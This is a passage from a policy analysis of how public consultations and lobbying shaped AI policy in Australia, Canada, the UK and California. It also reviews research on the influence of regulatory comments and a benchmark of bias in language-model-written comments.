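| Ten mandatory guardrails | Shelved | The expert group and Husic wanted them; business wanted them paused |
| Permanent expert advisory body | Dropped | Many respondents in 2023 wanted lasting expert advice |
| AI Safety Institute, with A$30 million | Added | Safety campaigners wanted an institute, but alongside binding rules |
| Attention to workers in the spread of AI | Added | Unions wanted workers to be central |

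In *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*, Johnson (2025) wrote that the government had given business what it wanted while "somewhat catering" to the unions. Business did get what it wanted, but the evidence that its lobbying caused this is weak. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, had recommended pausing the guardrails until officials had checked existing laws for gaps. Husic had also lost his post after the May election, and his successor, Tim Ayres, was less committed to the idea. Business may have influenced the Commission or Ayres, but the government could have had its own economic reasons for reversing course.

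The new institute takes over some of the work the advisory body might have done. The government announced it on 25 November, a week before the plan. MinterEllison's *Australia introduces a national AI plan* lists testing advanced systems and coordinating with regulators among its tasks. Because the institute sits inside the industry department, it is not a channel for outside advice. It was still recruiting staff in March 2026, according to *Australia's official plan for AI safety* (Bello y Villarino and Fraser, 2026).

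Campaigners who had asked for both an institute and a law got the institute but not the law. People who sent comments to the government in 2023 could reasonably have claimed in early 2024 that it had listened. Two years later, both of the main measures that officials had linked to those comments were gone.

### Canada's thirty-day sprint

Canada began its consultation without an AI law. A bill that contained an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act had lapsed in early 2025, when the session of Parliament ended. On 26 September 2025 the minister for AI, Evan Solomon, announced a task force of 28 people and a 30-day "national sprint" of public consultation, due to start on 1 October. The Government of Canada (2025) asked each task force member to consult their own network on one of eight themes and report in November.

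Many of the members were company executives, investors or computer scientists. Others included a researcher from a public-sector union, the head of the First Nations Technology Council and the co-president of LawZero, an AI safety non-profit. None came from a human-rights or civil-liberties organisation.

The public survey had 26 questions. Seven were about commercialising AI and building up Canadian companies, and three were about safety and public trust. One asked what supports would make Canada's industrial champions "own the podium".

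More than 11,300 people and organisations took part in the public consultation on Canada's next AI strategy between 1 and 31 October. *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), the official summary, calls it the largest in the history of Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the department that ran it. Individuals made up 83 per cent of respondents. ISED also received close to 300 separate papers and letters.

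ISED's web page *Engagements on Canada's next AI strategy* gives the technology sector's share of respondents as 35 per cent. The full summary shows that this is 35 per cent of the 1,860 respondents who named a sector, and that only about one in six respondents did so.

In *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, Scassa points out that short deadlines favour people with time and resources. The task force's reports came out in early February 2026, about three months after members were due to share their ideas, but the public got no extension.

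### Using AI to read the answers

The survey produced 64,600 written answers. ISED used four language models, from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to classify them by theme and tone. Staff checked samples at several stages, and ISED set a standard of at least 90 per cent success in sorting answers by what respondents were asking for. A 90 per cent success rate across the whole set would leave about 6,460 answers sorted wrongly. ISED paraphrased some of the models' output in its summary and copied some of it directly.

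The department called the result "thorough, unbiased reporting in record time". Outsiders can't verify that it was unbiased, because BetaKit's *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start* notes that the department did not disclose its prompts, its criteria or how it validated the results. Cohere's chief AI officer also sat on the task force, and the company's model helped to analyse the responses to a survey about supporting Canadian AI companies. There is no sign that Cohere's two roles affected the summary, but publishing the prompts would have made this easier to rule out.

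The summary rarely reports how many respondents held a given opinion. For example, it states that respondents "strongly emphasized" attracting talent and that many demanded strict regulation of generative AI, with penalties, but it gives no figures for either view. Geist (2026) argued in *An Illusion of Consensus* that this made the public look more united than it was. The department did say that respondents were divided between optimism and scepticism, and it published the full dataset so others could do their own counts.

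For *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*, the technology news site BetaKit searched the answers to the consultation for keywords. It found that 35.6 per cent of entries mentioned economic benefits and 34.6 per cent mentioned harms. Environmental harms came up in 27 per cent and productivity in 21 per cent.

These figures are a rough guide at best. Someone who writes that ethics rules stifle innovation uses the same keyword as someone who wants more of them. The questions also mentioned growth, risk and trust, which would have prompted people to use those words. Still, the count doesn't support treating economic growth as the public's clear priority. The minister's office didn't answer BetaKit's question about how officials had weighted the responses.

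### The boycott and the People's Consultation

Many rights groups had refused to take part. In an open letter that October, BCCLA's *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject "National Sprint" on AI Strategy*, they called the exercise a "pseudo-consultation" and made three demands:

- extend the deadline to 2 February 2026
- appoint a more representative task force
- rewrite the survey, which they said used leading language and put business interests first

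The letter started with more than 160 signatories, according to ICLMG's *Civil Society Launches People's Consultation on AI*, and eventually had 275. The government kept the task force and closed the survey on schedule, so it met none of the letter's demands.

The boycott wasn't complete. OpenMedia, a digital-rights group that had signed the letter, still submitted its views in *AI Strategy Consultation 30 Day National Sprint submission*, which also criticised the process.

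The other groups ran their own "People's Consultation". They had promised to publish submissions by 2 February but were only beginning to collect them in late January, according to Citizen Lab's *People's Consultation on AI Now Accepting Submissions* (2026). The consultation closed on 23 March. A week later, Cynthia Khoo of the Citizen Lab, a research centre at the University of Toronto, sent the results to the prime minister and other ministers in a letter that Marita (2026) forwarded to a mailing list. Khoo wrote that these views had been missing from the official sprint, partly because of the protest and partly because groups lacked the capacity to respond in time.

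The People's Consultation on AI attracted 65 submissions, some from local discussion groups. Future of Good's *People's Consultation on AI attracts 65 submissions to feds* (2026) reports, for example, that the Canadian Muslim Lawyers Association wanted mandatory equity and human-rights assessments of AI in the public sector, and that another group suggested taxing corporations that benefit from AI.

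People who boycotted the survey avoided giving it legitimacy, but they also left their opinions out of the dataset that officials, journalists and researchers would use. Their own consultation was about 170 times smaller. It also finished late. By that spring, Solomon was already describing the strategy as "ready to go".

### What reached the Canadian strategy

The government had planned to publish the strategy by the end of 2025. Prime Minister Mark Carney launched it on 4 June 2026 (Prime Minister of Canada, *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All*, 2026). In the foreword to ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), Solomon wrote that it reflects the voices, concerns and ambitions of those who took part. The table compares the strategy with some of the main requests in the official summary.

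| Request | Strategy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strict regulation of AI, with penalties | New privacy and online-safety laws, but no general AI law | Mostly refused |
| Certification based on risk | A "Canada Trusted AI Certification" programme to help people identify trustworthy products | Partly granted |
| Independent audits | $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, partly to evaluate models | Partly granted |
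| AI education, including through libraries | Free training for everyone, with public libraries as partners | Granted |
| Computing capacity under Canadian control | A new supercomputer and more public computing power | Granted |
| Consent and payment for creators | $50 million to help creators use AI | Mostly refused |

The law firm Fasken's bulletin *Canada's National AI Strategy* (2026) describes Canada's approach to regulation as more targeted than a single AI statute. Geist (2026) argues in *AI for All, Details to Follow* that the government put off many of the hard choices while spending heavily on adoption. The union federation NUPGE complains in *Dangerous gaps in federal government AI strategy* (2026) that the strategy lacks the necessary "strong legislation and regulation". On copyright, World Press Freedom Canada objects in *Liberal government ignores threat to news media and content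 creators* (2026) that the strategy does not address companies' use of journalism to train AI.

The granted requests are weak evidence that the consultation mattered. Canada had already launched a $2 billion programme for domestic computing capacity in 2024. The role for libraries is a more specific match, but libraries are an obvious place to teach the public about technology. Certification is the request most likely to have had an influence, since the programme is new, but the task force's reports also recommended "trust labels", so the idea could have come from either the respondents or the task force.

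The refused requests were consistent with the initial position of the minister, Solomon, who had already said, according to the October letter, that he would move away from "over-indexing" on preventing harm. Safety may be in the strategy more because of later events than because of the survey. In early 2026 it emerged that OpenAI had flagged and deactivated the ChatGPT account of the person behind a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, without telling the police. Solomon met the company to demand better safeguards, and the strategy promises to make conversations with chatbots safe.

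Unlike Australia's interim response, the strategy doesn't link its measures to particular comments, so it is almost impossible to test Solomon's claim to have reflected people's voices.

### The United Kingdom's single adviser

In July 2024 the British government commissioned Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had helped organise the 2023 AI Safety Summit, to write an AI Opportunities Action Plan. His plan, which the government published on 13 January 2025, contained 50 recommendations, including special zones for data centres and a twentyfold increase in public computing capacity for AI by 2030. In an official response the same day, the government committed to taking all 50 forward.

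Clifford therefore scored close to 100 per cent on preference attainment. He influenced the details, because he wrote them. But ministers chose him and set his task, and they wanted a plan for economic growth. Another adviser with the same brief might have recommended different measures with the same aim. Ministers did not publish a draft for comment, so civil-society organisations could not propose changes to a text as they could in Brussels.

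One recommendation was to reform the rules on text and data mining (copying works so that software can analyse them, for example to train a model). Clifford wanted the British rules to be at least as competitive as the EU's. The government had opened a consultation on copyright and AI on 17 December 2024, almost four weeks before it published the plan, so the published recommendation can't have prompted it, though ministers may have seen a draft.

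### The British copyright consultation

The government set out four options and named the one it preferred. AI companies could train on any work they had lawful access to unless the copyright holder had opted out, and they would have to be more open about what they used. The consultation closed on 25 February 2025 with more than 11,500 responses. A progress statement that the government published on 15 December gave the level of support for each option among people who had used the online survey:

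| Option | Support |
|---|---|
| Require a licence in all cases | 88 per cent |
| Leave the law as it is | 7 per cent |
| Allow training unless the copyright holder opts out (the government's preference) | 3 per cent |
| Allow training with no opt-out | 0.5 per cent |

Musicians, writers, publishers and record companies had campaigned hard, and people who make a living from copyright had the most reason to reply. The figures show how strongly those people objected, but they don't measure opinion among the British public as a whole.

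The campaign also worked through Parliament. Beeban Kidron, a film director and independent peer, led repeated attempts in the House of Lords to amend a data bill to require AI companies to disclose the works they had used. The Lords defeated the government several times, and the elected House of Commons removed the amendments each time. The bill became law in June 2025 without the disclosure requirement, but to get it passed, ministers accepted a requirement to publish an economic impact assessment and a full report on copyright and AI within nine months.

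In that report, published on 18 March 2026, the government said it no longer had a preferred option. It acknowledged that most respondents, particularly in the creative industries, had rejected the opt-out, and it wanted more evidence before changing the law.

There is strong evidence that the opposition as a whole caused this retreat. The government had put its original preference in writing, the campaign attacked that option, and ministers cited the opposition as a reason for abandoning it. The parliamentary record is independent evidence of how much trouble the issue was causing them. Other considerations probably contributed, such as doubts about the economic benefits and the lack of a reliable technical way to opt out, but critics had raised both during the campaign.

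There is only weak evidence that any one group was decisive. Large record companies and publishers wanted the same thing as unions and individual artists, and the votes in the Lords may have worried ministers more than the survey did. The campaign was also only partly successful, because the government dropped its own proposal without adopting the licensing requirement that 88 per cent of respondents had supported.

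## What studies of many consultations found

The cases so far cover what happened to particular requests, so they can't show how often advice changes a text. Campaigners and journalists mostly write about disputes that attracted attention, and those may be unusual. Some researchers have instead compared thousands of comments. Most of these researchers studied binding US rules, especially those of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), because agencies publish both the draft and the final text of such rules.

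### Who brings evidence to AI consultations

Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, counted the sources that commenters cited. They searched the Federal Register for notices about AI and kept 40, from 10 agencies, that were strongly connected to AI and led to an official response, such as guidance or a report. These notices had drawn 13,698 comments. The researchers removed 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, then dropped unreadable files, attached reports and copies of campaign letters, which left 2,664 comments.

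At least 8,327 of the short comments came from individuals. Many were probably artists writing about copyright, since the researchers took some of their data from NITRD, the office that collected responses on the 2025 action plan. The results therefore describe people and organisations that wrote long submissions.

A language model extracted the citations, and a regression compared types of commenter for comments of equal length. A business comment of average length had an estimated four or so citations, and a civil-society comment of the same length had 2.3 times as many, or about nine. Compared with businesses, the ratio was 2.4 for universities, 1.7 for trade associations and 0.6 for individuals. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did, and civil-society organisations more than three times as many.

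One worry is "information capture", in which companies gain control over regulators by supplying more technical material than anyone else can. Tran and colleagues found little sign of this in the public comments. But companies can also supply information in private meetings, and only they have the internal test results for their own models.

The study measures how much evidence commenters supplied, not its effect. The researchers did not check whether officials used any of the sources, and many of the notices never led to a rule to compare with the comments. Counting citations also doesn't measure balance, since a group that cites thirty papers on one side of a dispute scores higher than one that cites two from each side. The researchers call civil-society organisations "honest brokers", meaning that they widen the choices available to officials, but concede that their data don't record which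 choices a comment supports. They also found that 38 organisations accounted for 55 per cent of all citations to a commenter's own work, and that 13 of the 38 were civil-society organisations.

Evidence may help. Tran and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by Rachel Topazian and two co-authors, in which 115 former EPA regulators said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. But former officials may like to remember their decisions as evidence-based, so the survey is better evidence of what they wanted to receive than of what changed their minds.

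### How often rules change after comments

Early research found little evidence that business had more influence than other commenters. But *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) found that business comments influenced the content of final rules and other comments did not, according to *Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026). *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (Yackee, 2006) examined 40 rules and 1,444 comments from interest groups, and found that attention from Congress limited the groups' influence but attention from the president did not.

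In *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026), Alexander Love examined how agencies used public comments in 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. As Tran and colleagues summarise it, about two-thirds of the agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies cite comments to protect the rule in court while keeping control of its content.

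A commenter who asks an agency to keep a clause succeeds when nothing changes, so the two-thirds figure is not a failure rate. But Love's finding means that an agency's citation or thanks is weak evidence of influence unless the text also changed.

Fan and Yao broke EPA rules into separate duties, such as a deadline or a reporting requirement, and checked what happened to each one. They used 70,075 comments on 36 rules and could extract usable duties from 29 of the rules. The EPA revised 69 per cent of the duties that five or more commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5 per cent of the rest.

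The link between comments and revisions was weaker when duties were compared within the same rule, which makes it less clear that comments influenced the agency. The statistical range for that comparison ran from slightly lower odds of revision to almost three times the odds. Perhaps contentious rules draw more comments and the agency also rewrites more of each one. Most revisions affected duties that no commenter had addressed. It also made little difference whether commenters were for or against a duty. The EPA revised 68 per cent of duties with at least one supporter and 62 per cent of those with at least one opponent.

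A much larger study, *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026), had more encouraging results. It collected 42.3 million comments and 22,400 final rules from 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026, and used language models to match comments to the provisions they discussed. Of the comments matched to provisions that an agency had modified, 11 per cent contained wording that went directly into the rule. For added provisions, the figure was 26 per cent.

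Human reviewers confirmed only 80 per cent of a sample of these "direct" matches, which would bring the figures down to about 9 and 21 per cent. The percentages cover only comments that match text the agency changed or added, so they don't measure an ordinary comment's chance of success. A match also doesn't prove that the comment was the source of the text.

### Why the results conflict

The findings differ partly because the researchers counted different things. *When Will They Listen?*, from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, counted the issues that commenters raised on rules with a large economic impact. Leahey's *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule* counted duties, as Fan and Yao did.

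| Study | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Love | Agencies' citations to comments | About two-thirds came with no change to binding text |
| Mercatus Center | Issues raised by commenters | Agencies made a change on 42 per cent |
| Fan and Yao | Duties in proposed EPA rules | 69 per cent revised if five or more people commented, 51.5 per cent otherwise |
| Spangher and colleagues | Provisions in proposed rules | 57 per cent survived, some in modified form |
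| Leahey | Duties in proposed rules | One-third survived |

The studies in the last two rows address nearly the same question but reach very different answers. This may be partly because Leahey's method matches sentence structure, so it can't detect when an agency has rewritten a duty without changing its effect.

The Mercatus study found that agencies made a change more than half the time when a commenter only wanted clearer language, and much less often when the commenter wanted a different policy. The agencies answered legal objections at length but rarely changed the policy because of them. A study that counts every edit will therefore find more influence than one that counts only substantive changes.

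All these studies also miss some influence because they start too late. Holm and Goodwin (2025), in *Beyond Notice-and-Comment*, cite research showing that organised interests have extensive influence before the formal comment stage as well as during it. If a company persuades an agency to leave a requirement out of the draft, it has nothing to ask for later, and comparing the draft with the final rule will not reveal its influence. This probably leads researchers to underestimate companies' influence more than charities', because companies tend to have more contact with agencies before the comment stage.

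Interest groups can also lobby after the comments close. The White House's Office of Management and Budget reviews major rules before agencies issue them, and interest groups can ask for meetings. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied these meetings and argue that lobbying can work at this stage, especially when the groups agree with each other. The Center for Progressive Reform, which campaigns for stronger regulation, reads the study as showing that the process tends to favour business (Center for Progressive Reform's *New Research Affirms That Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway*). Researchers who studied only public comments would attribute any resulting change to the wrong people or fail to attribute it to anyone.

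### Mass campaigns, coalitions and politicians

Campaigns that send large numbers of similar letters do little to change a rule directly. *Lost in the flood?* (Balla, Beck and colleagues, 2022) studied 1,049 such campaigns across 22 EPA rulemakings. An earlier working paper, *Lost in the Flood?* (2019), reports that the agency gave the campaigns a limited procedural response and no substantive one. A likely reason, according to Holm and Goodwin, is that mass comments contain little new information. The organised groups in their research instead sent huge submissions that seemed designed to build a record for a later lawsuit.

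Campaigns may still work through politicians. In *Policy Influence*, Devin Judge-Lord identified the coalitions that lobbied on a sample of rules and coded whether each got what it wanted. Coalitions with more members of Congress on their side were more likely to win, and large public campaigns tended to have more members of Congress involved. *Conclusion*, also by Judge-Lord, argues that campaigns most likely influence agencies indirectly, by attracting the attention of Congress. The letters may not be what brings the politicians in, since a prominent issue attracts both. Judge-Lord acknowledges this but points out that making an issue prominent is often the purpose of a campaign.

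Political rank may matter less than one would expect. In *Why Comment?*, Kinnard (2026) studied comments from members of Congress on rules that the US securities regulator proposed between 2010 and 2022. The regulator was no more responsive to committee chairs or members of the majority party than to other members, but it responded more to better comments. Kinnard measured responsiveness by whether the final rule cited the comment. Love's results show that a citation may mean little.

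Allies also seem to matter. The Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* describes work by Maraam Dwidar, who found that agencies were especially likely to change rules for coalitions of diverse organisations. Judge-Lord's *The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking* reports on 182 rulemakings in which community groups and tribal governments were among the least likely to get their demands met. Agencies were more likely to change rules when public-interest law organisations raised the same concerns. The law organisations' legal skill may explain the difference, but they may also choose cases they expect to win.

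### Lobbying success in the European Union

European researchers have relied more on preference attainment, which compares the final law with what each group wanted. Heike Klüver's *Lobbying in the European Union* (2013) covers 56 policy issues. Klüver found that a group's success depended largely on the information, public support and economic weight that the coalition on its side of the issue could offer. In a 2015 study of 70 legislative proposals, Andreas Dür, Patrick Bernhagen and David Marshall found that business did worse than citizen groups, often because it was defending existing law against proposals for more regulation.

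The second finding uses a different baseline from the American research on business influence, which is why the two seem to contradict each other. By this measure, a company that wanted no new law and got a mild one has lost, even if it got the strictest clauses removed. Mistral and Aleph Alpha would have lost on the AI Act's rules for models, although both were content with the result.

In *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament*, Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues (2023) tried to find links between lobby groups and legislators automatically. They collected 48,970 position papers from 2,558 organisations, along with speeches and amendments by members of the 2014–2019 Parliament. They used language models to summarise the texts and software to score how similar each pair was in meaning. They then removed pairs that contradicted each other, such as a speech praising a data-transfer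 agreement with the United States and a paper attacking it.

No list of proven connections exists, so the researchers tested their scores against records of who had met whom and who had reposted whom on Twitter. Their best method scored a pair that had met above a pair that had not 78 per cent of the time, which is well above chance but far from enough to accuse anyone. At the cut-off they chose, the method caught about a third of the pairs that had reposted each other and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the others. Because so few pairs had reposted each other, only about one in twenty flagged pairs would have done so.

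Some of the remaining pairs may share views without showing it on Twitter. But as Suresh and colleagues stress, similar views don't prove influence, particularly since groups often prefer to lobby people who already agree with them.

Copied wording is better evidence of influence. *David and Goliath* (Ruohonen, 2019) describes a project called LobbyPlag, which found that members of the European Parliament had copied amendments to data-protection law from Amazon, eBay and the American Chamber of Commerce, and also from privacy groups. This shows that lobbyists' text reached the amendments, but showing that it reached the law would require following each amendment through the vote and the trilogue.

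### Do these findings apply to AI?

None of the studies that measured changes to rules focused on AI, and their results may overstate what a comment on an AI policy can achieve. The threat of a lawsuit gives agencies a reason to read comments on binding rules carefully, but that threat doesn't apply to executive orders or action plans.

Comments could be more useful in AI policy, however, because the small office behind the 2025 action plan lacked the EPA's decades of experience and large scientific staff. The former EPA regulators' remarks about data and technical advice also fit Dean Ball's account of the comments on energy.

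The research on campaigns seems to apply better to AI policy. Artists' comments on copyright got nothing into the US action plan, while British artists, who also had allies in the House of Lords, made their government retreat. This is consistent with Judge-Lord's view that campaigns work through legislators, though these are only two cases.

### Comments written by AI

Language models make it cheap to write a plausible comment, which could help small groups that can't afford a specialist. Spangher and colleagues used part of their data to build DOCKETBench, a benchmark that tests what such comments contain. They gave five models the text of proposed rules from 558 rulemakings and asked how each rule should change. Other models broke the answers into separate claims and compared them with claims from people who had commented on the same rule.

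With ordinary prompts, only 18 to 30 per cent of the models' claims matched something a person had said. The models were much better at imitating the style of public comments. They also commented on nearly every provision, while people concentrated on a few that mattered to them.

The researchers looked at cases in which a model and a person had addressed the same point, to see whose positions the models' responses matched. The table shows how often they agreed.

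| Model | Agreed most with | Agreed least with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Government bodies, 68 per cent | Labour unions, 38 per cent |
| GPT-5-mini | Government bodies, 65 per cent | Labour unions, 48 per cent |
| GPT-5 | Industry, 68 per cent | Labour unions, 61 per cent |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Government bodies, 47 per cent | Labour unions, 26 per cent |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Government bodies, 68 per cent | Expert organisations, 40 per cent |

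Human commenters agreed with each other 75 per cent of the time, more than any model agreed with them. Unions' positions were unpopular with other human commenters, and the models agreed with unions even less. About three-quarters of the unions' claims concerned safety, compared with 6 per cent of the models' claims.

The models also rarely rejected a proposal outright. About 5 per cent of their claims did so, compared with 30 per cent of human claims. GPT-5-mini mostly suggested modifications, and 60 per cent of its arguments were about procedure. A rights group that pasted a draft rule into one of these models might therefore get a polished letter that accepted the rule's basic approach.

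Telling a model to write as a union member did little to fix this. Giving GPT-5 relevant facts from other comments helped more: the share of its claims that matched a claim made by a human rose from 18 to 25 per cent. A group that supplies its own evidence and demands would presumably do better, but the benchmark did not test that.

These models are now well behind the best available, and the researchers ran the GPT-5 models on a low reasoning setting. GPT-5 already showed a much smaller gap between industry and unions than the weaker models showed between their extremes, so the bias may have shrunk further. The bias still matters for officials because at least seven US federal agencies report using AI to help analyse comments. If a model summarising thousands of letters has the same bias, it could play down the views of unions and campaigners without anyone intending it.

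### How California used the comments on its AI report

California has an unusually clear record of what happened to advice on frontier AI. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier models, and asked three experts to help the state develop a better approach. Their working group released a draft in March 2025 and received more than 60 submissions through an online feedback form. Academia, industry and civil society each contributed at least a quarter of them.

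The final version of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) came out on 17 June. It summarises the criticisms of each section and lists what the group changed. It doesn't name the commenters, so readers can connect a type of criticism with a change but can't credit the change to a particular organisation. The group says its changes reflected further review and new developments in AI as well as the feedback.

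One change concerned reporting of "adverse events", or harm that comes to light after a model's release. Several commenters complained that the draft didn't define its key terms, and some warned about the cost and practical difficulty of a state database. In the final report, the group put more emphasis on starting with a narrow definition, so that important reports would not get lost among trivial ones. It also recommended requiring developers to report and letting users do so voluntarily.

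Newsom signed SB 53 that September. The law requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days, and lets members of the public report them too. The definition is narrow and covers only four kinds of incident, such as death or injury resulting from the theft of a model's parameters or from a loss of control over a model.

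There is moderate evidence that the report shaped this part of the law. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said he was drawing on the report's recommendations when he expanded it in July 2025, and the law has both the narrow definition and the two kinds of reporting. The evidence that the 60 submissions made a difference is weak, because the group describes its change as adding emphasis to a point already in the draft.

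The law follows the report less closely on which companies to cover. Commenters disagreed about using training compute as a threshold, and the group responded by strengthening its criticism of relying on compute alone. SB 53 still defines a frontier model by a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Adding a revenue test follows the group's advice not to rely on compute alone, but the group had also called general thresholds based on a company's size "generally undesirable", since a small company can build a dangerous model.
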